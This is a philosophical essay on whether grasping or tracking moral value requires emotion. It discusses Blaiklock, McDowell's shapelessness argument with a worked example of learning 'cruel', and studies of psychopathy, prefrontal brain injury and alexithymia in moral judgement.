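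In *Emotions and the phenomenal grasping of epistemic blameworthiness*, Magalotti similarly argues that blaming emotions let people grasp that someone is morally blameworthy, and that if people generally have no such emotions about bad reasoning, they cannot grasp that someone is to blame for reasoning badly. Most teachers would say they understand what it is for a student to be at fault for a careless inference. If they are right and feel no resentment about the inference, people can understand at least one kind of blameworthiness without a blaming emotion.

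Kauppinen may still be right about how feeling changes people. He suggests that a wrong someone has felt is harder to explain away. A commander who knows that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity to a million enemy civilians, but feels nothing about it, will be tempted to look for an excuse or exaggerate the military advantage. This is a good reason to want commanders to have feelings, even if feeling only keeps their minds on something they already understand.

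### Imagining emotions one has never felt

Blaiklock rejects Goldie's claim that Irene has to feel fear to understand danger in the new way, but accepts the more general claim that a person needs some emotional life to understand value concepts fully. He thinks she does not need to have felt the particular emotion that matches each concept.

His argument builds on Samuel Scheffler's distinction between valuing something and believing that it is valuable. Scheffler believes that bird-watching and the study of Bulgarian history are valuable, but does not value them. He is not excited at the prospect of seeing a rare bird, or disappointed when he misses one. To value something is partly to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it. A person without emotions could therefore believe that things are valuable, but would not value any of them.

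She could still learn that shame is the appropriate response to certain acts. Blaiklock thinks she would not understand why it is appropriate, because she would not know what it is like for anything to matter. This is how he interprets Deonna and Teroni's remark about the point of evaluative practices. She would understand shame only as an outsider, much as an economist may say that the point of football is to refresh workers for Monday morning, although that is not the point it has for the players.

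Scheffler does seem to understand quite well why other people value bird-watching. Blaiklock thinks this is because Scheffler has valued other things and can imagine caring about birds in a similar way. Following Richard Moran, Blaiklock distinguishes this dramatic imagination from hypothetical imagination, which is only supposing that something is true. It is easy to suppose that Shakespeare set *Macbeth* in England, but much harder to imagine being relieved at Duncan's murder, because that requires taking the point of view of someone who would be. Blaiklock thinks that by trying to imagine what an experience would be like, people can sometimes learn what an unfamiliar emotion is like.

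Someone who has loved people but never lost one might come to understand grief in this way. They would find it harder to understand "gopa", which in Allan Gibbard's example is the sense of glory that headhunters feel after killing an enemy, because they would also have to imagine having very different values. The creature without emotions can suppose that she is grieving, as anyone can suppose that *Macbeth* is set in England, but she cannot imagine what it would be like to lose something she cared about, because she has never cared about anything.

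Many examples of learning from fiction do not test Blaiklock's view, because readers often have real emotions about imaginary events. When Emma insults Miss Bates in Jane Austen's novel, a reader may feel real disapproval. Hutton's Wilma also feels real horror at what she reads. An example showing that imagination can replace an emotion would need a reader who only imagines having that emotion.

It is unclear how much emotional experience is enough. A person who had only ever felt mild pleasure at music would have very little to help her imagine guilt. Blaiklock says the answer depends on the resources of a person's imagination, which seems right but makes the general claim rather vague.

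Blaiklock's argument may also be open to his own objection to Goldie, that the feel of the emotion is merely "plugged in". To avoid this, he relies on Deonna and Teroni's theory of emotion, on which to feel shame is to feel one's body ready to hide from other people, so its feel is not arbitrarily connected with the shameful. But if readiness to hide makes shame suitable, the creature can learn about that by watching people. She can see that they hide their failings because they would lose the respect of others if exposed. Blaiklock can answer that she would not understand why anyone wants respect. That is a serious gap, but it seems to come from her never having wanted anything, and he would still have to show that wanting must involve feeling.

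Blaiklock and Kauppinen also disagree about when a person needs to feel something. For Kauppinen, someone grasps that an act is wrong, in the full sense, only if she has a suitable feeling and at least accepts that it points to a reason. This suggests that Jean loses his grasp whenever his guilt subsides, though Kauppinen also speaks of a lasting disposition to grasp value, which Jean could keep while asleep. For Blaiklock, a person who has once had the relevant emotions, or can imagine them well enough, doesn't need to feel anything at the time to understand why guilt is appropriate. This makes it easier to say that a magistrate who feels nothing about her fortieth cruelty case still understands cruelty.

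### Judging and caring

Another argument for connecting moral recognition with feeling starts from motivation. It would be odd for someone to say that eating meat is wrong and then order a steak without any reluctance. Some philosophers, known as internalists, explain this by saying that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least a little motivated not to do it. Many of them add, following Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to act. If both claims are true, judging an act wrong must involve something besides belief, and the obvious candidate is something like affect.

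The usual objection appeals to the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but does not care about them. For example, a salesman might sell worthless investments to pensioners. He agrees that this is wrong, and can explain why: they trust him and will be left with nothing. Yet he has no wish to stop, and avoids only what might get him caught. David Brink argues in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that such a person is conceivable and that internalists cannot simply rule him out.

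R. M. Hare suggested a reply in *The Language of Morals* (1952). When someone like the salesman calls his fraud "wrong", he may be using the word as if in inverted commas, to mean only that other people call it wrong. He would then be like the lodger who has memorised his neighbours' opinions and has none of his own. This may be true of some amoralists. But suppose that everyone the salesman knows thinks it is fine to keep hens in cages, and he argues, with good reasons, that they are mistaken, while still eating the eggs. He can hardly be reporting what other people think.

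Internalists can say that the salesman still has not mastered the word. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compares the amoralist to a blind person who has a reliable way of telling which things are red. Philosophers disagree about whether she has mastered colour words, and her accuracy does not settle the dispute. Smith thinks the amoralist's accuracy does not settle his case either. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the amoralist refutes internalism outright, but it gives no reason to think that the salesman fails to make a moral judgement.

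Smith's positive argument is that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation normally changes too. If she becomes convinced that she should vote for a different party, she will usually want to vote for it. Someone who denies internalism has to explain this by the good person's general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about such things as honesty and their friends, and that caring only about doing right would be a kind of fetish. But the argument is about good people, and a philosopher who believes in amoralists can accept that good people care directly about such things.

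Smith's version of internalism is weaker than the one in the original argument. He holds that someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for a depressed woman who knows that she ought to visit her mother but has no wish to go. It may also allow for the salesman, who would be irrational. But if he can recognise that his fraud is wrong while irrationally failing to care, recognising that it is wrong does not require motivation.

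Jean's case does not settle the dispute, because an internalist can say that Jean was slightly reluctant to rob the boy but that his anger at the world was stronger. Even if internalism is true in its strong form, the argument still has to show that motivation requires feeling, and each can occur without the other. Kauppinen describes someone who reads about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti and is angry, but is not moved to act because there is nothing left to do. A person can also fill in a tax return to avoid a fine without feeling anything in particular. An internalist who ruled out the salesman would have shown that nobody can judge an act wrong without some motive to avoid it, but not that the motive has to be felt.

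## Can someone learn where a value concept applies without sharing the feelings behind it?

Deonna and Teroni's creature without emotions learns which acts are shameful by watching other people. John McDowell's paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives a reason to doubt that she could learn this way. If his argument works, someone who does not share a community's concerns may be unable to sort new cases as its members do. The creature would then fail to track which acts are shameful, whatever we say about knowing or grasping that they are.

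### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that a value judgement expresses an attitude rather than a belief. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists divide a thick concept into a description and an evaluation, and hold that people can master the description on its own. On this view, someone who calls an act cruel has noticed some non-evaluative feature of it and dislikes acts with that feature. An outsider who doesn't share the dislike could still learn to spot the feature.

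McDowell replies that there may be no such feature. He accepts that two acts cannot differ only in that one is cruel. But this does not mean that cruel acts share anything that someone could describe without using "cruel" or another evaluative word. If they don't, the outsider has no basis for classifying the next act, however many cruel acts she has seen. Insiders can classify new cases because they see why cruel acts belong together.

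Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects examples from philosophers who find this plausible. Margaret Little mentions kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. She thinks nobody can say what these have in common, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin imagines an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a young child who badly wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but it might be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, it might be kinder to share after all. Kirchin thinks such variations could continue indefinitely.

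*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives an example of filial piety. A man who is no longer young puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, and Chinese onlookers regard this as a pious act. A foreigner who has seen several such dances might notice what they have in common, and could correctly predict that people will call the next one pious, without knowing why they do. McDowell's argument requires the foreigner to have trouble predicting whether they will call a different kind of act pious, such as a son's turning down a distant job to stay near his parents.

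Philosophers have mostly used McDowell's remarks in debates about thick concepts. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that the remarks are about evaluation in general, so the argument should apply to "wrong" as well as to "cruel".

Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, McDowell thinks that even a pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6 relies on inclinations that he acquired in training and that other people share. But nobody thinks the pupil needs feelings about even numbers. If the comparison is good, an outsider needs to see the same similarities between acts that the community does, and it remains to be shown that she can do this only by sharing the community's anger or pity.

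McDowell thinks that learning where a moral concept applies involves coming to share the feelings behind it. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, discuss a bully who sees nothing wrong with teasing a shy newcomer at a boarding school. They take McDowell to hold that training could change how the bully sees the teasing, somewhat as training can lead someone to hear jazz as more than noise. On this account, seeing that the teasing is wrong already includes wanting it to stop, so a bully who learned to see this would also come to share the feelings behind the concept.

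### Two versions of shapelessness

McDowell's idea is known as shapelessness, a label that Simon Blackburn gave it. It is worth separating two versions:

- **Weak shapelessness:** no short non-evaluative description fits all and only the cruel acts, actual and possible.
- **Strong shapelessness:** there is no non-evaluative pattern that unites all and only the cruel acts, not even one too complicated for anyone to state.

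Väyrynen counts only the strong version as shapelessness. He also distinguishes it from the claim that the *meaning* of "cruel" does not include a non-evaluative pattern. That claim could be true even if all cruel acts fitted such a pattern, since people might discover the pattern by thinking about ethics rather than from the word's meaning.

The strong version needs the qualification that a mere list does not count as a pattern. Because cruelty supervenes on other features, one could in principle describe every possible cruel act in complete non-evaluative detail and join the descriptions with "or". But if descriptions are matched to the verdicts "cruel" and "not cruel" arbitrarily, knowing the verdicts for a thousand acts reveals nothing about the next one. A pattern has to allow someone who has seen only some of the acts to classify others correctly.

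Weak shapelessness doesn't prevent tracking, just as people can recognise their friends' faces without being able to give a description that would pick them out. But if strong shapelessness is true, an outsider who relies solely on non-evaluative features can sort new kinds of case correctly only by luck. McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern. Väyrynen says the boldest conclusion he has seen defended is Kirchin's, that strong shapelessness is true for all we know. He adds that it is also false for all we know.

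### Whether learners need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to McDowell in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how descriptive information changes people's moral judgements. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again.

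Tsu sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from learning. Nobody learns a moral concept by meeting every act it applies to, because people are finite and have limited time. Yet after enough examples they can classify acts they have never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that learners have picked up a pattern, perhaps an enormously complex one. They say the same about games. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except a network of overlapping resemblances, so one game may resemble a second in one way and the second may resemble a third in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then have at least one of the features in the network, and that this is itself a pattern. If cruelty is similar, the pattern lies in the non-evaluative features of the acts, where an outsider who doesn't share the feelings behind the concept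 could find it too.

Tsu objects that they do not explain how anyone could learn so complex a pattern, and offers other explanations of how people learn concepts. Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that penguins are birds than that robins are, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature all birds share. John Horty thinks that competence with a concept partly means knowing generalisations that have exceptions, such as that birds fly, and knowing when they don't hold.

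These objections to the claim that all cruel acts have something in common do not make it harder for an outsider to learn to track cruelty. She could learn what typical cruel acts are like, or that it is normally cruel to hurt an animal for fun. Similarly, in Tsu's example, people apply the word "jade" to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tsu thinks it is trivial to say that what all jade has in common is being one or the other. Even if that is a trivial theory of what jade is, a trader who can recognise both minerals can still sort jade correctly.

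A better answer from McDowell's defenders is that the pattern may be visible only to people with the right concerns. Any learner has to treat some similarities as more important than others. An insider who cares about being left out will see the forgotten invitation as a little like the kick, but an outsider may think the kick is much more like the spinal tap, since both hurt. Tsu describes this as the view that the shape comes from us. Insiders group the acts together because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their interests, feelings and sense of humour.

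This would explain why an outsider failed, but it does not show that she would fail. People's responses are also part of the world, and she can study what provokes them. Väyrynen points out that response-dependence implies strong shapelessness only if nobody can describe the relevant responses and conditions in purely non-evaluative terms. Describing them this way may be hard, because insiders sometimes respond badly and the outsider has to know which responses to ignore. If there are response-independent conditions for fit, as Berker suggests there may be, she can avoid this difficulty.

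Väyrynen's main objection is that the pattern in McDowell's examples may have nothing to do with value. Perhaps nobody can say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, or what unites all horses without using the concept of a horse. Biologists identify some anatomical structures that keep their role even when the underlying genes or cells change. So even if nobody can specify which acts are cruel without using the word "cruel", that is not evidence that applying the word requires feeling.

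He adds that words may seem shapeless because their use varies with context. An old bumblebee is much younger than an old redwood, so a learner who saw only ages and the label "old" would find no pattern until she knew what kind of thing each was. Similarly, context determines how much of other people's happiness someone must sacrifice for her own to count as selfish. Once we know that amount, we can pick out the selfish acts without thinking of them as selfish.

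### Learning "cruel" from eight acts

In a hypothetical example, a learner is given descriptions of eight acts in terms of three features and is told which of the acts insiders call cruel.

| Act | Bodily pain caused? | Pain intended? | Consented to? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy kicks a dog to hear it yelp | Yes | Yes | No | Cruel |
| A boxer punches his opponent in the ribs to hurt him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not cruel |
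| A doctor performs a spinal tap on a willing patient | Yes | No | Yes | Not cruel |
| A commuter accidentally treads on a stranger's foot | Yes | No | No | Not cruel |
| A man sticks pins in a doll, hoping to hurt a rival | No | Yes | No | Not cruel |
| A wrestler tries to twist his opponent's arm but loses his grip | No | Yes | Yes | Not cruel |
| A driver accidentally splashes a pedestrian's coat | No | No | No | Not cruel |
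| A barber cuts a customer's hair | No | No | Yes | Not cruel |

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting acts. The eight acts cover every combination, so only one rule fits all the labels: an act is cruel if and only if it causes bodily pain, the agent intends the pain, and the victim does not consent. More examples described by the same three features could not improve this rule. If the rule's answer for a new act differs from the act's label, either the label is mistaken or the learner needs different features.

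She now tries the rule on two new acts. A prison officer finds it tedious to check the letters a prisoner gets from his wife, so he leaves them in a drawer and says nothing, though he knows how much they matter to the prisoner. The prisoner concludes that his wife has given up on him. In the second case, a dentist skips the anaesthetic to save time. His patient agreed to a filling, but not to having it without anaesthetic. Suppose insiders call both acts cruel. The learner's rule gives the wrong answer each time, because on her three features withholding the letters is just like splashing a coat, and skipping the anaesthetic is just like treading on a foot.

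She can improve the rule by counting distress as well as bodily pain, and by replacing "intended" with "intended, or foreseen and easy to prevent". The rule then classifies both new acts as cruel, and the original eight keep their labels. But it also classifies a nurse's vaccination of a frightened toddler as cruel, because the toddler does not consent and the nurse foresees pain that she could easily prevent by putting the needle away. Insiders do not consider the vaccination cruel.

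The obvious repair is to say that the agent could have prevented the pain without giving up anything important, but "important" is an evaluative word. To avoid it, the learner needs further facts, such as how dangerous the disease is and how many minutes the dentist saved. A defender of McDowell will say that only someone who already sees what matters could choose the right facts, and that there will always be another exception. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that each repair has used a non-evaluative difference between the acts, and that insiders must be responding to such differences too.

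Some cases will stay disputed whatever features the learner adds. Suppose the prisoner never expected letters and, as far as he can tell, is no worse off without them. Some insiders will still call the officer cruel, while others will say he wronged the prisoner without being cruel to him. Some may also think the dentist was callous but not cruel. Such disagreements are not evidence of shapelessness, because we cannot expect a learner to agree with insiders more than insiders agree with each other.

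Insiders can also agree about how to apply a term and be wrong. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is about which acts a term correctly applies to, whereas the outsider learns from what insiders apply it to. If she learned "cruel" in a village where everyone enjoyed bear-baiting and nobody thought it cruel, she might become very good at predicting how the villagers use the word but less good at identifying which acts are cruel.

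The example also gives the learner a lot of help. Whoever chose to record pain, intention and consent rather than the weather already knew roughly what cruelty is, and so did whoever suggested the repairs to the rule. So even if the final rule classified every act correctly, this would not show that someone without the insiders' concerns could have found it.

### Understanding feelings without sharing them

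The learner in this example has only labelled cases, but many real outsiders know much more. An anthropologist might live among people with a strict code of honour and come to understand what makes them proud or ashamed, while thinking the code foolish. When someone offers a man an expensive gift, she can imagine how he would feel about accepting it, and so predict whether his neighbours will think he has dishonoured himself. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, accepts that a sympathetic observer can follow and anticipate a community's use of a thick concept without adopting it herself.

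McDowell's argument is not a good reason to deny that someone can learn where a value concept applies without sharing the feelings behind it. The argument is a problem only for a learner who has nothing but labelled cases to go on, because she has no access to the point of the concept. Yao relies on McDowell's idea that nobody can grasp "shameful" from outside, but that idea is about grasping the concept. Even if it is true, an anthropologist who doesn't share the feelings may be able to predict how people will use the word.

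But her success would not show that tracking is possible without affect. She does not share her hosts' feelings about gifts, but she has felt pride and shame about other things and can draw on these to imagine how her hosts feel. A better test would be someone who has never had such feelings but has learned a great deal about other people's, as Goldie's Irene knew about fear before she was ever afraid. Such a person could know that a prisoner who gets no letters will probably think his wife has left him, and that people dread this more than a sore tooth. These facts are non-evaluative, and they would help that person classify the officer's act correctly.

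### What performance on new cases would show

In a fair test, the learner would classify new kinds of act on which insiders already agree. If she had seen a boy kick a dog, for example, classifying another boy kicking a cat would prove little. The descriptions would have to avoid words like "callous", and she would have to work out for herself which features matter.

Suppose someone who had only labelled cases passed this test by agreeing with insiders nearly as often as insiders agree with one another. This would be strong evidence against strong shapelessness for "cruel", since she would have to be relying on some non-evaluative pattern in the descriptions. Weak shapelessness could still be true, because she might not be able to state the pattern. McDowell could also still be right that a value concept need not have such a pattern, and the result for "cruel" might not hold for "wrong".

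Failure would be harder to interpret, because she might have seen too few examples, lacked information about the context, or been a poor learner. Her failure would support McDowell if she kept making as many mistakes about new kinds of act however many examples and facts she was given, while insiders continued to agree. Given Väyrynen's objection, we would also want to know how well she applied "game" or "horse". If she failed with these as well, her failure with "cruel" would not show anything special about value.

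Suppose the outsider who had only labelled cases failed, but a second learner, who knew about other people's feelings without sharing them, succeeded. That would suggest that the pattern depends on people's concerns, but that a learner can use information about those concerns without sharing them. We could conclude that tracking the pattern requires feeling only if the second learner also failed, despite knowing as much about people's feelings as those who succeed. Researchers can run this test on a large scale with computer models trained on human moral judgements, but many of these models have also been trained on text in which people describe their feelings, so they are not comparable to the outsider with only labelled cases.

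## Moral judgement in people with reduced or damaged emotion

Philosophers can imagine an outsider who knows all about other people's feelings and has none of her own, but psychologists have to study real people. People with psychopathy feel little empathy or guilt, and tend to be impulsive, manipulative and superficially charming. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often lose much of their capacity for compassion, shame and guilt. People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings.

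All of these people still have some affect. Patients with prefrontal injuries can be short-tempered, and they reject unfair offers of money in a laboratory game more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and someone who feels no guilt may still enjoy a meal or resent an insult. A person with alexithymia may feel a great deal without being able to say what they feel. So even if all of them judged perfectly, someone who thinks moral judgement requires affect could attribute their success to the feelings they still have. The studies are more useful for finding out what happens to moral judgement when feeling is weaker than usual.

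### Judging with less feeling

If people have to feel something each time they recognise a wrong, those who feel much less should make more mistakes. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood with twelve patients who had injuries elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. All six had weak bodily responses to emotionally charged pictures, and a clinician rated five as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their intelligence was generally intact, and earlier research suggests that such patients still know the usual social and moral rules.

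The participants read fifty short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one described. The patients answered much like everyone else when the scenario had nothing to do with morality, and when the harm was impersonal, as in turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They differed only on some of the 21 scenarios involving "personal" harms, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The comparison groups almost unanimously rejected the acts in eight of these, and the patients all rejected them too. Nobody, for example, thought they would abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The other thirteen scenarios were harder, such as whether to smother a baby to save several other people. On these thirteen, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of either comparison group.

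Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgements about the hard cases. The easy cases are better evidence about whether people need a feeling each time they recognise a wrong. A separate group of volunteers had rated the easy and hard scenarios as equally emotional. If people could recognise wrongs like abandoning a baby only by feeling horrified, the patients should have had trouble with that case too, but they judged it normally. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew. The rules against harming people and in favour of saving lives both count against abandoning a baby for convenience, but they conflict when smothering a baby would save other people.

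The hard cases also don't show that the patients had become worse at tracking wrongness. The healthy participants disagreed with each other about these cases, and a utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most welfare, may say that the injury improved the patients' judgement. The participants were also asked what they would do, rather than what was acceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues gave 102 students a set of dilemmas and asked both "Would you do it?" and "Is it acceptable?". Students with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers to the first question but not to the second.

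The patients may also have felt something. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites a study in which patients with similar injuries sweated less than other people when they considered personal dilemmas, which is compatible with a faint feeling.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas of the same kind to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. During a stressful task, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Yet all three groups gave similar answers to the dilemmas and accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care about the difference.

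Fourteen people are too few to establish that there is no difference. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders said yes more often by 20 to 40 percentage points, and these gaps could easily be chance or could be real. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of .14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Differences in psychopathy therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, so even .14 may be too high.

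Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers to dilemmas as signs of a deficit, so some of this small correlation may reflect a disagreement about ethics. The correlation was also no stronger for personal dilemmas (.06) than for impersonal ones (.09), though we would expect it to be if weak feeling were responsible. However, the results varied a great deal between studies. A 2021 study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found no meaningful link between their total psychopathy scores and their decisions, but found links with separate components of psychopathy, some of them in opposite directions, which a total score could hide.

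People with alexithymia differ from others in much the same way as the patients with prefrontal injuries. In the study of alexithymia that cites the sweating experiment, people with more of the trait gave more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, which the researchers attributed to less concern for the victim. Eric Dolan (2025), in *How psychopathy connects alexithymia to decisions that sacrifice others*, reports a newer study with a similar result, which was stronger among people who also had psychopathic traits. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, and thoughtful people disagree about the dilemmas. It is also hard to tell whether someone who has trouble naming her feelings feels less or only reports less.

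Together, these findings make it unlikely that people need a strong feeling each time they classify an easy case correctly. They are weaker evidence that people can know something is wrong without relying on feeling. Patients injured as adults learned their moral rules while they could still feel compassion and guilt, and someone like Milona can argue that those earlier feelings still justify the patients' moral beliefs.

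### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

Someone might give the right verdicts and still not have the concept of a moral wrong. He might think, for instance, that hitting people is wrong only in the way that talking in class is wrong, because there is a rule against it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test in the 1970s to see whether young children think like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains how it works. A researcher describes two kinds of bad behaviour and asks the same questions about each. A typical child answers like this:

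| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said it was all right? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school with no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts | It's against the rules |

Most children distinguish moral from conventional wrongs by the age of four. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair tested this distinction in twenty adult offenders, half of whom scored high on psychopathy. The psychopathic offenders did not make the distinction, and they were less likely to mention a victim's welfare when explaining why something was wrong. Blair attributed this to a lack of response to other people's distress. Children normally find it unpleasant to see someone cry, and he argued that this is how they come to treat hurting people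 differently from breaking a dress code.

But the offenders made the opposite mistake from the one this explanation suggests. As Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable even if the rules allowed them, rather than that hitting people would then be fine. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. If so, they may have been able to draw the distinction but chosen to condemn everything, since offenders who want to be released have little reason to tell a psychologist that some rules do not matter.

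Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made 109 offenders divide the acts between the two categories, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything equally. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the offenders' performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. According to Levy, offenders who scored higher on the emotional component did worse. He also argues that the forced choice helped the offenders because it showed them that there was a distinction to find, which they might not have drawn for themselves.

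The results for adolescents are mixed. In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, Dolan and Fullam compared young offenders with high (45), medium (31) and low (39) psychopathy scores. The three groups distinguished moral from conventional transgressions equally well under normal rules. When the researchers changed the rules to allow the acts, the high scorers drew the distinction less well than the medium scorers. The high scorers also tended to judge both kinds of act more permissible than the low scorers did, whereas Blair's adults had condemned everything. It is hard to see how the same lack of feeling could explain both the adolescents' leniency and the adults' strictness.

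Even a clear failure on the task would be hard to interpret. Luca Malatesti describes a dispute between sentimentalists and rationalists over what the supposed failure of psychopaths shows about moral understanding, and rationalists can appeal to the part that IQ played in the later results. The task may also not identify moral judgements very well. Turiel took moral wrongs to involve harm, injustice or violated rights, but people in many non-Western cultures treat a wider range of acts as moral wrongs. Someone who thinks that eating a certain food is wrong everywhere, and that no authority could make it right, has not confused morality with convention just because Turiel would class rules about food as conventional.

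Success on the test is also hard to interpret, because by the time an offender takes it, he has heard parents, teachers, judges and prison therapists explain why hitting people is worse than breaking a dress code. He may be repeating what he heard. To check whether the psychopathic offenders were lying about the dilemmas, Cima and colleagues also asked their participants how important it is to keep a promise to a friend and not to steal. But everyone knows the expected answers, so a liar could have given them too.

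Some evidence suggests that people high in psychopathy do not only repeat other people's verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American participants whether they personally found certain acts acceptable and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy were simply reporting what society thinks, their answers to the two questions should have matched. The review concludes that psychopathy is associated with different personal standards and, to some extent, a different idea of what society accepts. These participants therefore seem to have had opinions of their own, but these may not have been *moral* opinions, since someone can find an act acceptable in the sense that he would not mind doing it.

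The evidence therefore does not refute the claim that feeling is part of the concept of wrongness. Its defenders can say that the offenders who sorted the acts correctly had learned the distinction from other people, had only part of the concept, or had the whole concept because they still had some feelings. Only unfamiliar kinds of act could test the first reply, because everyone has heard opinions about hitting and stealing. Better verdicts would not show that someone understood why the acts were wrong, either. Blair's question about reasons comes closer to testing that understanding, but a person can learn to answer "because it hurts" without having it.

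### Injuries in adulthood and injuries in childhood

Patients injured as adults had already learned right from wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether people need feeling to *learn* it. Better evidence comes from two patients whom Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999). Both had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were sixteen months old. As adults they had normal basic intellectual abilities, but behaved very badly towards other people and reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. People injured as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still say what they ought to do.

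In *Arrested development* (2014), Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was injured in childhood with patients injured there as adults. They asked about simple situations in which someone could benefit by breaking a moral rule or physically harming another person. Patients injured in childhood were more likely than comparison participants to endorse the selfish act. Patients injured as adults rejected selfish rule-breaking as often as other people did. Taber-Thomas and colleagues conclude that the region is needed for learning to take other people's welfare into account, and that early damage to this emotional system interrupts moral development.

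A person who learned to make moral judgements with the help of feeling can apparently go on making many of them after losing most of that feeling, whereas a child who never had it may not learn to make them. This difference is the best evidence for any of the stronger readings of "must".

The evidence is limited, though. Few people injure only this part of the brain in infancy, so the samples are small. The region also does more than produce social emotions. The two patients Anderson and colleagues described were insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions and did not respond normally to punishment. A boy who cannot learn from punishment may fail to learn many things, including not to hit his sister, even if he feels sorry for her when she cries. And someone who endorses a selfish act, like the salesman who defrauds pensioners, may know that it is wrong and not care.

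Psychopathy might be a second test, because many people who have it seem to have lacked empathy since childhood. If feeling for others were necessary for learning moral value, they should have learned it badly. Taber-Thomas and colleagues report that people with psychopathy were as selfish in their judgements as the patients with early injuries. But Cima and colleagues included three dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit only the person doing it, and the psychopathic offenders they tested were no more willing to do so than anyone else. The groups were small and the scenarios differed, so these results may not conflict.

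Psychopathy also should not be treated as a natural version of an early prefrontal injury. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed brain-imaging research and found that most tests showed no relationship between psychopathy and the middle part of the frontal lobes. Studies of offenders raise another difficulty. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues combined 477 results and found that antisocial groups had more trouble working out what other people feel than sharing those feelings. An offender who judges badly may therefore lack information about his victims as well as, or instead of, sympathy for them.

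The evidence from early injuries supports the claim that human children learn right from wrong partly by feeling, and perhaps that they cannot learn it well otherwise. It does not show that every possible learner would need feeling, because children learn about harm mostly by being hurt, seeing others hurt and being told off, and a child who cannot respond to any of these has very little else to learn from.

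### Feelings that change a verdict

Researchers have also studied what feeling contributes to moral judgement by inducing it. If people normally judge acts by how they feel, an unrelated feeling might distort their judgement. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged acts more severely when they were disgusted by something irrelevant, such as a foul smell or a dirty desk. In an earlier experiment, people hypnotised to feel disgust at a neutral word condemned acts more severely when the description contained that word.

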